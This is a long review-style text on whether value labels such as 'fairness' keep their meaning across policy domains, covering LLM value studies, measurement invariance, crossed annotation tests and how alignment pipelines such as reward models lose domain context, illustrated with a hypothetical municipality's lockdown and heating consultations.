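The effect of a change of topic is easier to isolate when the format stays the same. Chen, Choi and colleagues (*Growth First, Care Second?*, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums, on careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

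They then calculated how often each value won. If 200 dilemmas offered a choice between growth and security and a model chose the growth option in 120, growth's winning rate against security would be 0.60. A value's overall score is the average of its winning rates against the other three.

Exploration and growth scored higher than benevolence and connection for all three models in all four forums, although for DeepSeek the difference was not statistically significant on the men's forum. Within this order, two values shifted with the topic. Security and stability won more often on the women's forum than on the careers forum, and exploration and growth won less often. Both differences were significant for every model, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.04. The agreement among the models is limited evidence because they all answered the same dilemmas. Many other pairs of forums could also have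 been compared, and some of those differences would be significant by chance.

If the shift is real, it may reflect differences between the dilemmas rather than models caring more about security when they advise women. In the career dilemmas, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, as when someone wonders whether to leave a dull but steady job. On the women's forum, it was between security and respect, and some of those dilemmas may involve a threat to somebody's safety. The top-level label "security" covers both stability and physical safety. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. In the five scenarios that set self-direction against security, people who follow their own judgment mainly risk losing predictability and stability. A model with fixed priorities could reasonably choose security more often when physical safety is at stake than when only job stability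 is.

*Knowing But Not Doing* found a similar division by subject. The ten models' choices about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and their choices about work, money and education formed another. Within each subject, the models made nearly identical choices.

### What Claude expresses in conversation

People rarely present an AI system with two labelled options. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined what values Anthropic's Claude models expressed in ordinary use. From 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment and not just facts. A language model then listed the values behind Claude's answers, producing 3,307 labels.

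The most common labels were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 per cent. Three quarters of the labels each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent. The frequency of many labels depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually frequent in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Autonomy also took different forms, including "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "team autonomy" at work.

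These differences in frequency are a poor guide to how Claude ranks the values. Conversations in which Claude strongly resisted a user are better evidence, because Claude put another value ahead of doing what the user wanted. But they made up 3.0 per cent of the sample and typically involved requests likely to break Anthropic's usage rules, so they are a narrow basis for working out how Claude ranks values on other subjects.

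### When the conversation changes the answer

The experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that if a municipality had a chatbot discuss the heat network with residents before asking what they value most, the discussion could alter their answers. Two hundred American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, about a job, a family conflict and moving out of home, and completed part of a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

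After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had only read the text did. On a six-point scale, the difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the difference came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences had nearly disappeared.

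The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift. The municipality's chatbot would also take up residents' time, so it could have the same effect. A larger consultation would not solve the problem, because the average shift went in the same direction with all three models and would not cancel out over thousands of residents. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so satisfaction ratings would not reveal the shift. The researchers recommend measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again later.

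### Poor measures or different stakes?

One explanation for the gap between general and situated priorities is that questionnaires measure priorities badly. The questionnaire in Re3Culture has only about two items per value. Wording also affects scores, at least for language models. When Huang, Qin and colleagues rephrased their prompts, the models' questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for their choices in scenarios.

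The questionnaires do measure something, since people's average scores in the same study correlated at 0.79 with those from an earlier, published sample. Schwartz also designed them to capture what guides people across many situations, so predicting a single ranking is a hard test. A weak tendency can add up over many decisions, though slowly. If a questionnaire had a 53 per cent chance of correctly predicting each of 101 independent comparisons between the same two values, it would get most of them right only about 73 per cent of the time. Such a questionnaire might help describe a population but would be little use in deciding one resident's heating charge.

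The other explanation is that people have stable priorities, which lead to different choices depending on the facts and stakes of each situation, as with the visitors and the boiler. This fits the reversal between conformity and self-direction. Breaking the law often harms other people, while an unusual career mainly affects the person who chooses it, so someone with fixed priorities could put conformity first in one case and self-direction first in the other. The adolescents Daniel and colleagues surveyed also had fairly similar priorities as family members, students and citizens, after accounting for noise in the short scales.

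*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for a stable core of values in language models. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and found that each model's answers varied around a fairly fixed centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country in the comparison. However, people within a country disagree with one another, so one person's repeated answers would probably also vary less than a country's.

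This explanation is too flexible, because one can explain almost any reversal after the fact by supposing that the stakes were different. Yao and colleagues did not ask participants how much was at stake in each question, so their data cannot be used to test it. People may also overlook a value that they would consider important if reminded of it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as having several priorities, of which only some are active for a given question and affect the answer. Maio and colleagues' experiments fit this model, because people who thought about a typical case of discrimination then treated others more equally but did not rate equality as more important. If the resident had simply not thought about carbon monoxide, a reminder could change her ranking even though neither her weights nor the facts had changed.

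Some researchers no longer look for a single ranking per person. The system in *Value Faces* (2026) uses people's existing conversations to build a separate profile for each of their relationships. This avoids assuming that the priorities someone expresses to a manager also apply when they talk to a sister, but it does not explain why the profiles differ.

Poor measurement is probably the main reason the questionnaire did little better than guessing, since it had few items per value and the test used only the top value in each ranking. It is a less convincing explanation for the reversal, because random errors in the questionnaire could not affect averages that come only from the situated rankings. Differences in stakes, and in which values the questions brought up, seem more likely to explain the reversal.

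The municipality could learn more by asking the resident how many serious illnesses a ban on visitors would have to prevent each year before she supported it, and how many the boiler rule would have to prevent. If she gives similar numbers and finds the two rules equally intrusive, her weights have probably stayed the same, and officials can apply them to both decisions. If she wants the boiler rule to prevent ten times as many illnesses, officials can't apply her weights from one decision to the other.

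## How to test whether a label keeps its meaning

Officials can compare a resident's priorities in two domains only if the value means the same thing to her in both. They can't observe meaning directly, so they have to look for cases that people still classify differently after ruling out other explanations.

### Ruling out the other explanations

The simplest test puts one case into two domains. The hypothetical municipality could describe a rule that costs every household 200 euros, although some households earn three times as much as others. Residents read the description once as a lockdown measure and once as a heating charge, and each time they say whether the rule is fair. Suppose many of them give different answers. Before officials conclude that "fairness" has changed its meaning, they need to have taken several precautions:

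1. Against a frequency shift, they use the same mix of fair-looking and unfair-looking rules in both domains. Someone who has just read 50 outrageous rules may judge the next one leniently, and kappa also depends on how common a label is.
2. Against a wording shift, they use the same plain vocabulary in both descriptions and change only the name of the policy. If they use real comments, they can replace "turbine" or "face mask" with a neutral word such as "measure".
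3. Against an application difference, they state the facts that matter, such as who pays, how much, and whether anyone gets compensation.
4. Against a priority shift, they ask whether the rule is fair separately from whether it is acceptable. A resident can think a rule unfair and still worth having.
5. They put the questions to the same people in both domains, in random order and some weeks apart.

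The first precaution can spoil the test if officials apply it carelessly to real comments. To balance the comments, they need a provisional label for each one. If they use the old lockdown classifier to choose the "fairness" comments about heating, they will leave out those that only a different definition of fairness would cover. They should include comments that either definition might cover, plus some chosen at random.

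The third is the hardest, because people fill gaps in a description with what they know. British participants in the study by Hanel and colleagues seldom thought of electric fences as an example of family security, but a Briton who learned that the homicide rate in Brazil was 25 times as high as in the United Kingdom might well think of one. Officials can ask residents who change their answer to explain why. If a resident replies that shops got compensation during lockdown, officials can add this to both descriptions and ask again.

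### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare questionnaire scores from different countries. They call a questionnaire invariant if its answers relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group. The usual model is

x = τ + Λξ + ε

where **x** lists a person's answers and ξ is how strongly the person holds each value, which nobody can observe directly. The loadings Λ give the rise in each answer when ξ rises by one unit. The intercepts τ are the expected answers when ξ is 0, and ε covers everything else that influences an answer.

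Suppose an item about equal treatment has a loading of 0.8 in both domains, but an intercept of 3.5 for lockdown and 4.0 for heating. A resident with ξ = 1 would score 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3 for lockdown and 4.8 for heating. Her ξ is the same in both domains, but officials comparing the scores might wrongly conclude that she cares more about fairness in heating.

Researchers test for invariance by adding constraints one level at a time and checking how much worse the model fits:

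| Level | What must be the same | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | The general structure of the values, but not their scores |
| Metric | The loadings Λ as well | How values correlate with one another and with other things, such as voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Average scores |

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested a 57-item questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It has three items for each of 19 values, which are a finer division of Schwartz's original ten. They measured fit partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit. A model needed a CFI of at least 0.90 at the configural level, and the CFI could then drop by no more than 0.01 at each further level.

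| Values | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (such as universalism) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (such as self-direction) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (such as security) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (such as power) | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch accept the first three sets of values as metrically invariant, although openness to change slightly exceeds the limit. Self-enhancement failed even at the configural level, on a different measure of fit. No set came close to scalar invariance, so researchers can't use these scores to say that people in one country value security more than people in another.

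Metric invariance is weaker evidence that the values mean the same in each group than Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest. The test compares items with one another, so it can miss a change that affects all of them equally. If residents read "fair" as "identical" in every item about lockdown and as "according to need" in every item about heating, the loadings could stay the same. A failed test doesn't necessarily show that the meaning changed, either. Agreement with an item about obeying rules might rise during a pandemic because breaking the rules does more damage then, which would be an application difference.

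A questionnaire can also pass an invariance test in one comparison and fail it in another. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports scalar invariance between men and women but only metric invariance between age groups for the same questionnaire. Neither result is evidence about whether a label keeps its meaning between lockdown and heating.

### The same questions in two domains

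To test whether a label keeps its meaning across domains, researchers have to name the domains in their questions. Schwartz's questionnaires don't name any, because he designed them assuming that a person has the same priorities at work, at school and at home. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* notes that researchers who study value measurement tend to take this assumption for granted.

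The adolescents in *Value differentiation in adolescence* answered items that named a context, such as "as a student, it is important to me to be creative". The researchers put each context on its own page and varied the order. In every context and cultural group, the values had the pattern of similarities and oppositions that Schwartz's theory predicts, but their importance differed between contexts. Benevolence was most important to the adolescents as family members and as citizens, while achievement was most important to them as students.

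That looks like priorities shifting while meanings stay stable. However, the check on the pattern of values is closer to the configural level than to the metric or scalar level, and being creative as a student may involve different things from being creative at home. A wish to answer consistently probably did not hide larger differences, since in the researchers' other samples, people who rated only one context gave similar results to people who rated them all. A municipality could run the same check by giving some residents only the lockdown questions and others only the heating questions, then comparing their answers with those of residents who answer both.

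### Differential item functioning

An invariance test covers a whole set of items. To find out which item causes trouble, researchers test for differential item functioning, which means that people with the same level of a value respond differently to an item depending on their group or, here, the domain. For an item with a yes-or-no answer, they can fit a logistic regression:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂D + β₃θD

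P is the probability of a yes, and θ is a score for how strongly the person holds the value in that domain, preferably calculated from other items. D is 0 for lockdown and 1 for heating. If β₂ and β₃ are both 0, the domain makes no difference to P once θ is known. A resident who cares more about fairness in heating than in lockdown will have a higher θ for heating, so her change of priority is not evidence that the item changed meaning.

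Take the item "A fair rule is the same for every household", with β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 1. If β₂ = 0.8 and β₃ = 0, more residents say yes in the heating survey at every level of θ, which is called uniform differential functioning. If β₃ = −0.8 as well, the size and direction of the difference depend on θ, which is called non-uniform:

| θ | Yes, lockdown | Yes, heating, β₃ = 0 | Yes, heating, β₃ = −0.8 |
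|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% | 55% |

In the last column, the answer is a much weaker indicator of how strongly a resident holds the value. Perhaps people who care a lot about fairness no longer think it requires identical rules. That would be a reason to suspect a meaning shift, although missing facts about heating could produce the same figures. Each resident answers in both domains, so the analysis also has to account for the dependence between their two answers.

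Han and Paruzel-Czachura, in *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners*, used both kinds of test on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, comparing 382 Polish prisoners with 382 people without convictions. The five-foundation model failed at the configural level, with a CFI of only 0.760. Each foundation also had at least one item that functioned differently in the two groups.

Prisoners may well understand some of the items differently, but the low CFI is poor evidence of this, because a model that fits neither group would also produce a low CFI. Other studies have also had trouble with the five-foundation model. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, reports that the model did not converge in a study of 27 countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* reports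 better results from 30 societies, though the loadings still differed. In the Netherlands, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* found the short version unsuitable for comparing men with women.

Han and Paruzel-Czachura then used alignment, which estimates group averages while allowing a few items to work differently across groups. After alignment, prisoners scored lower than the other group on care and fairness, by 0.61 and 0.77 standard deviations, and higher on loyalty, authority and purity. An earlier analysis of the same people had found the same pattern without alignment, so biased items don't always reverse a conclusion. But alignment handled each foundation separately, so it did not fix the model of all five together. Loyalty also missed one of the paper's own criteria for success (92 per cent against a required 95).

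### Labelling the same texts under two definitions

Questionnaires require new answers from residents. A municipality that has only their written comments can instead use a crossed annotation test, in which annotators label the same texts under two definitions. To test the label "fairness", they would label comments about energy twice, once under the pandemic consultation's definition and once under the energy consultation's. The texts are the same both times, so their facts and vocabulary can't explain a difference in the labels.

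The definitions need some editing first, because annotators who took a pandemic keyword such as "1.5 meter" literally would never find a match in comments about solar panels. The pandemic definition of fairness should therefore read something like "the same rules apply to everybody", and the energy definition something like "people divide costs and benefits properly".

Here is an invented example with 200 energy comments:

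| | Fairness under the energy definition | Not fairness under the energy definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness under the pandemic definition | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Not fairness under the pandemic definition | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The two labels agree on 40 + 110 = 150 comments, so agreement is 0.75. The label applies to 35 per cent of the comments under the first definition and 30 per cent under the second, so chance alone would produce agreement of

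0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.56

and kappa is

(0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

Officials who compared only the totals, 70 and 60, would see a difference of ten comments, but 50 comments are classified differently. One of the 30 might be a demand that every village take the same number of turbines, and one of the 20 a demand that people in draughty homes pay less.

Annotators often contradict themselves, so a kappa of 0.43 does not show that the definitions differ. They might have disagreed on 50 comments even if they had used the *same* definition twice. The result shows a shift only if agreement between repeat labels under one definition is clearly above 0.75. To measure this, the annotators should make four passes through the comments, two under each definition, in random order. They need a few weeks between passes, because an annotator who remembers her earlier answers will look more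 consistent than she is, which would exaggerate the difference between the definitions.

Let D₁₂ be the share of comments that get different answers under the two definitions, and D₁ and D₂ the shares that get different answers when annotators repeat the first or the second. The excess disagreement is

D₁₂ − (D₁ + D₂) / 2

This formula has a useful interpretation. Suppose an annotator has a probability *p* of applying the label to a comment under the first definition and *q* under the second, and the passes are independent. The comment's expected contribution is

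[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

so the expected excess is 0 only if every comment is equally likely to get the label under both definitions. If annotators never contradicted themselves, it would be the share of comments whose label changes. In the example D₁₂ is 0.25. If repeat labelling disagrees on 24 per cent of the comments, the excess is 0.01 and there is hardly any sign of a shift. If it disagrees on 10 per cent, the excess is 0.15.

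The test compares written definitions, but it doesn't show whether residents use them. This matters because the definitions in the Dutch lists came from researchers who read machine translations. To find out, researchers could ask residents to judge a few of the 50 disputed comments by their own sense of "fair", without showing them either definition. If their judgments match the energy definition on comments about energy and the pandemic definition on similar cases about lockdown, the change in meaning comes from the residents and not only from the researchers.

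### When annotators disagree

People disagree a lot about which values a text expresses. If one team labels the lockdown comments and another labels the heating comments, a difference between the teams can easily look like a difference between the domains. Repeats cost more, but they help distinguish the two.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected 32,370 labels from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts from X. Each label was a set of ratings, from 0 to 6, of how strongly one post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Participants first completed a training session and then had to get at least two of four test posts right to continue. Two people's ratings of the same post still had an average rank correlation of only 0.201.

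That number somewhat overstates the disagreement. Most ratings were 0, so if two people each see a single value in a post and pick different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues also left out pairs in which somebody rated every value 0, including some who agreed perfectly. They recommend using the correlations only for comparison. People agreed better with the average of the other raters (0.260) than with one other person, and less well with GPT-4o working from a prompt (0.165).

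The disagreement was related to people's own values and political party. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see humility, stimulation and several other values.

An invented case shows what this could do to a comparison of domains. Suppose people who care a lot about societal security see it in 40 per cent of comments, and everyone else sees it in 20 per cent, whatever the subject. If three quarters of the lockdown team care a lot about it, but only a quarter of the heating team do, the label will appear on

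- 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35 per cent of the lockdown comments
- 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 per cent of the heating comments

Nothing about the comments or anybody's definition differs between the domains. Labelling more comments would only measure the false difference more precisely. The difference disappears if one team labels both sets.

People's individual labelling habits are regular enough to predict. Epstein and colleagues asked every participant the same 25 questions about posts that people in a pilot study had disagreed on. They combined the answers with the output of GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned on labels with high agreement. The resulting personal predictions correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.334, compared with 0.294 for the fine-tuned model alone.

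*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) found even less agreement about the values in comments that a crossed test might use. Five people labelled 50 explanations from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân with 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. Fleiss's kappa was 0.514 for the topic of each comment but 0.014 for the values, barely better than chance. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted each person's value labels better when its prompt included that person's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for ten comments. Average F1 rose from 0.217 to 0.351. The baseline prompt contained no examples, so some of the gain may have come from having any examples rather than from information about the person.

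The invented kappa of 0.43 looks excellent next to 0.014 but mediocre next to the topic labels, so general rules about what counts as a good kappa don't show whether a definition has changed. The relevant comparison is between results from the same annotators on the same texts. It is also safer to calculate the excess disagreement separately for each annotator, because in a team of five, one person with an unusual reading of the energy definition could account for most of the average.

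### A baseline from the same domain

Distance measures such as Tomea's need a similar comparison, so officials have to find out how large the distances are when nothing has changed:

1. They split the lockdown comments into two random halves, keeping all of a participant's comments in the same half.
2. They train a classifier on each half, extract the word lists for fairness and calculate the distance.
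3. They repeat this with a few hundred different splits.
4. They calculate the distance between lockdown and heating using samples of the same size as the halves, with the same share of fairness comments.

Suppose the distance between the domains is 1.9. If 95 per cent of the distances between halves are below 2.1, 1.9 is not unusual. If 95 per cent are below 1.2, the word lists differ by more than chance, although new vocabulary or different facts could still be the reason. The sample sizes in the fourth step have to match because small samples give unstable word lists, which tend to be further apart.

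Random halves give the lowest possible baseline, since both contain the same mixture of subjects from the same weeks. Officials should also split the lockdown comments by subject, for instance into those about schools and those about nursing homes. If these two groups are as far apart as the lockdown and heating comments, the difference between the two consultations is no greater than the differences within one of them.

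*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of this kind to compare language models' priorities with people's. Twelve models each ranked 140 moral statements ten times at each of two randomness settings. The paper reports two separate measures: how well a model's repeated rankings agreed with one another, and how closely they resembled the human rankings. Some models produced nearly the same ranking every time.

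If a municipality uses a language model as its annotator, the model may give a comment the same label every time under one definition. Repeat disagreement will then be close to zero, and even a trivial difference between two prompts will look like a shift. Zheng and colleagues found that rewording the prompt noticeably changed the rankings, so paraphrases provide a better baseline for a language model. Officials can write the pandemic definition in several equivalent ways, measure how often the labels change between versions, and then check whether the energy definition changes them more often.

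### What would count as no shift

A test with 20 comments would hardly ever find a significant difference, so failing to find one does not show that a label has kept its meaning. A very large test can detect differences too small to matter. When Schwartz and Cieciuch required the loadings for self-transcendence to be equal in all 49 groups, with 53,472 people in total, the chi-squared statistic, which measures misfit, rose by 2,815 for 576 extra constraints. That is overwhelming evidence that the loadings are not exactly equal. But the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by only 0.006, so they reasonably accepted the loadings as equal enough.

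Their limit of 0.01 works much like an equivalence margin, the largest difference researchers will treat as unimportant. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, or they could always find one that gives the answer they want. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their plans for an invariance test ahead of any results.

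For the crossed annotation test, suppose officials set a margin of 0.05 for the excess disagreement. They then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval. If the whole interval is below 0.05, they conclude that there has been no shift that matters. If the whole interval is above 0.05, there has been one. If it includes 0.05, they need more data. In these invented results, the definitions disagree on a quarter of the comments every time:

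| Comments | Repeat disagreement | Excess disagreement | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | Shift |
| 200 | 24% | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 | Undecided |
| 800 | 24% | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No shift |

The intervals treat the passes as independent samples. If there are several annotators, officials would do better to resample both comments and annotators to see how much the excess varies.

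The margin should depend on how officials want to use the labels. If fairness leads the next value by 12 percentage points in the consultation, relabelling five comments in 100 can't change which value comes first. But if only four comments in 100 express a value, every one of them could lose the label without the excess reaching 0.05. For a rare value, the margin has to be a fraction of the comments that carry the label under either definition.

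An average can also hide a change that affects only a few people. If nearly all the comments come from homeowners, the two definitions may give almost every comment the same label and differ only on the handful that mention rented flats with bad insulation. Officials who expect such a difference should set a separate margin for those comments before the labelling starts, and collect enough of them to test it.

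## What an alignment pipeline can do about shifts in value meaning

A test can show that residents define fairness differently for lockdown and heating, but someone still has to build a system that uses the right definition. Suppose the hypothetical municipality commissions an AI assistant to draft energy proposals and answer residents' questions. The developers ask what residents value, and officials send them the list from 2020. An alignment pipeline is the series of steps that turns such a list into the assistant's behaviour, and each step can lose information about the domain the values came from.

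### From a remark about hairdressers to an answer about heating

In 2020, a resident wrote that hairdressers shouldn't have to stay shut while garden centres opened. An official filed the remark under "fairness" and kept only the label. The label doesn't show that she was comparing two kinds of business rather than households with different needs, so nobody reading the list in 2022 can tell whether her remark applies to heating.

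The developers can turn the label into a written principle. If they write "be fair", the assistant has to supply its own definition. If they take "apply the same rules to everybody" from the old guidelines, they carry over the lockdown definition, and the assistant will probably recommend a flat charge.

They can also train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. These choices don't show why someone preferred an answer. Yao and colleagues point out that a preference can reflect an answer's accuracy or fluency as well as its values. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators agree on only about 65 per cent of such comparisons, partly because the questions leave the circumstances open. The paper borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen,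 who called a judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. A preference for treating all shops alike is probably non-basic, but the training data doesn't mark it as such.

During training, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get high scores from a reward model. An ordinary reward model gives a single number even for subjects missing from its training data, so a guess about heating looks the same as a well-supported score about lockdown. After training, the definition of fairness is spread across the assistant's weights, so officials can't look it up.

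Evaluation won't reveal the problem if the testers also use the 2020 definition. A lockdown classifier can likewise score well on heating comments if annotators labelled them under the old guidelines. When a tenant later asks the assistant why she has to pay as much as the owner of a villa, it answers that residents chose fairness as a leading value, and she has no way of knowing that they were talking about shops.

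### Noticing the change

Officials could prevent much of this by storing more than a word. A fuller record might look like this:

- Label: fairness
- Domain: relaxing the lockdown, spring 2020
- Definition: the same rules apply to everybody
- Example: hairdressers and garden centres should reopen on the same date
- Not discussed: rules that cost some households more than others

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) proposes linking such records in a knowledge graph, which would show how the values from one context relate to those from another. Filling in the extra fields takes a few minutes per label, but it does not guarantee that a model will use the definition. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference when they added official definitions to GPT-4o-mini's prompt.

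If the pipeline records the domain in which values were elicited, it can flag unfamiliar domains with a simple check. When someone asks about heating and the record covers only lockdown, the assistant says so or refers the question to a person. An automatic flag based on a text's similarity to the stored examples would be less useful because it responds to wording. It would react to "radiator" even if fairness still meant the same thing, and miss a change in the meaning of fairness behind "everyone should pay the same" because the phrase looks familiar.

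A reward model could also report its uncertainty. The one in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) represents the chance that people prefer one answer to another as a Beta distribution, not a single number. For example, Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05. A developer could send the less certain estimates to a human reviewer. That would help only if the estimates became less certain for heating, but models can give confident but wrong estimates on subjects absent from their training data.

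A more reliable check is to have people label some cases from the new domain. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues compared three ways of choosing those cases, using residents' explanations from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. They trained a Dutch language model on labelled explanations from 10 per cent of the participants, then added more in rounds, chosen at random, by how uncertain the model was, or by how far participants' choices conflicted with their reasons. The three methods did not differ significantly, and with each, the model came close to its best micro F1 of 0.64 after training on roughly 30 per cent of the explanations.

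Random choice is a sensible default, especially when a meaning may have shifted, because a lockdown classifier can be confidently wrong about the comments officials most need to see.

### Eliciting again on a small sample

Officials can also ask some residents about heating and give those answers priority over the old ones. They don't need many labels to adapt a classifier, since fine-tuning on 10 per cent of the data on a new topic was enough to match training from scratch, though it caused some forgetting. They may need even fewer to adapt a reward model. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to infer a user profile that helped predict other preferences. The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* takes example preferences as part of its input, so developers can change the examples without retraining it.

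This method assumes that the examples share one criterion, which is more plausible for one person than for a town. If tenants in badly insulated flats make up 5 per cent of residents, a random sample of 32 people will include none of them about 19 per cent of the time. Officials should recruit such tenants deliberately and keep the groups' answers separate if they conflict. The main burden falls on residents, who have to give their time again for every new domain.

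### Definitions beneath a general label

The municipality could keep "fairness" as a general label and store a definition for each domain beneath it, as in Osman and d'Inverno's graph. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) usefully represents a person's values in two separate parts, a matrix that records how well each option does on each value and a list of weights that records how much each value matters.

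Suppose two residents both give fairness a weight of 0.6 and low administrative costs a weight of 0.4. On a scale from 1 to 7, both rate a flat charge 5 for costs and a charge adjusted for insulation 3. Resident A rates the flat charge 7 for fairness and the adjusted charge 2, while resident B rates them 2 and 6. Their weighted totals are:

| | Flat charge | Adjusted charge |
|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 |
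| Resident B | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 |

They want opposite policies although their priorities are identical. A record of the weights alone would hide this.

The matrix still doesn't separate what people mean by a value from what they believe about the facts. In an example from the paper, a man rates car sharing as safer than driving himself because he thinks he drives badly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call this his interpretation of safety, but he may define safety as his friends do and know something about his own driving. To tell these apart, officials would have to record the reason for a rating as well as the number.

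Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use these records to form several group agreements instead of one. Each person states how far they are willing to move from their own ratings and weights, and a program links people whose positions are close enough. On data from a PVE and from the European Values Study, this method gave individuals substantially higher utility than earlier methods. But utility here means closeness to a person's own position, so several agreements will nearly always fit people better than a single one. The municipality can set only one tariff, so it would still have to choose between the groups.

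### Values tied to contexts

Moral Graph Elicitation collects definitions and contexts together. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, about a possible abortion, a child who refused to do homework, or the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
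2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account, then wrote a "values card". The card lists what someone who holds the value pays attention to when choosing.
3. Participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the second value ranked above the first for that context. An algorithm first developed for ranking web pages then combined these votes to find the leading values.

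The cards split up labels that a list would keep as single items. "Honesty", for instance, becomes several cards, including one about qualifying a claim to match the evidence and another about speaking in line with one's authentic self. For the municipality, "fairness" might become one card about noticing who gets an exemption and another about noticing costs that a household can't avoid. The first could take priority for rules that everyone must follow, and the second for bills that people must share.

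The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links between them. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. These are good results for such divisive subjects, but the stories probably helped, because the researchers designed them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the outcome.

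Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether cards written for one question were useful for another. Participants saw a mixture of cards and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. This suggests that a detailed card can transfer better than a one-word label. But a program had already picked the cards most similar to the participant's own, and all three questions asked how a chatbot should answer someone. Questions about lockdown and heating may have less in common than these three did.

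The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work, but they did show GPT-4 using the cards in a conversation. If a municipality ran 500 interviews of about 15 minutes each, residents would spend about 125 hours on them.

### Telling the model the context

Pitis and colleagues deal with the reward model itself. Their method first identifies the context of a request, then scores the answers for that context. It divides the model's error into two parts. Let T be the true advantage of one answer over another, M the model's estimate if it knows the right context, and G its estimate for the context it has guessed. Then

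|T − G| ≤ |T − M| + |M − G|

Suppose residents prefer an adjusted heating charge to a flat one by 3 points. A reward model told that the subject is heating estimates 2, but one that applies the lockdown context estimates −2. The second estimate is off by 5 points, of which 1 comes from inaccuracy within the right context and 4 from using the wrong one. Stating the context would remove those 4 points, but better training on heating would not.

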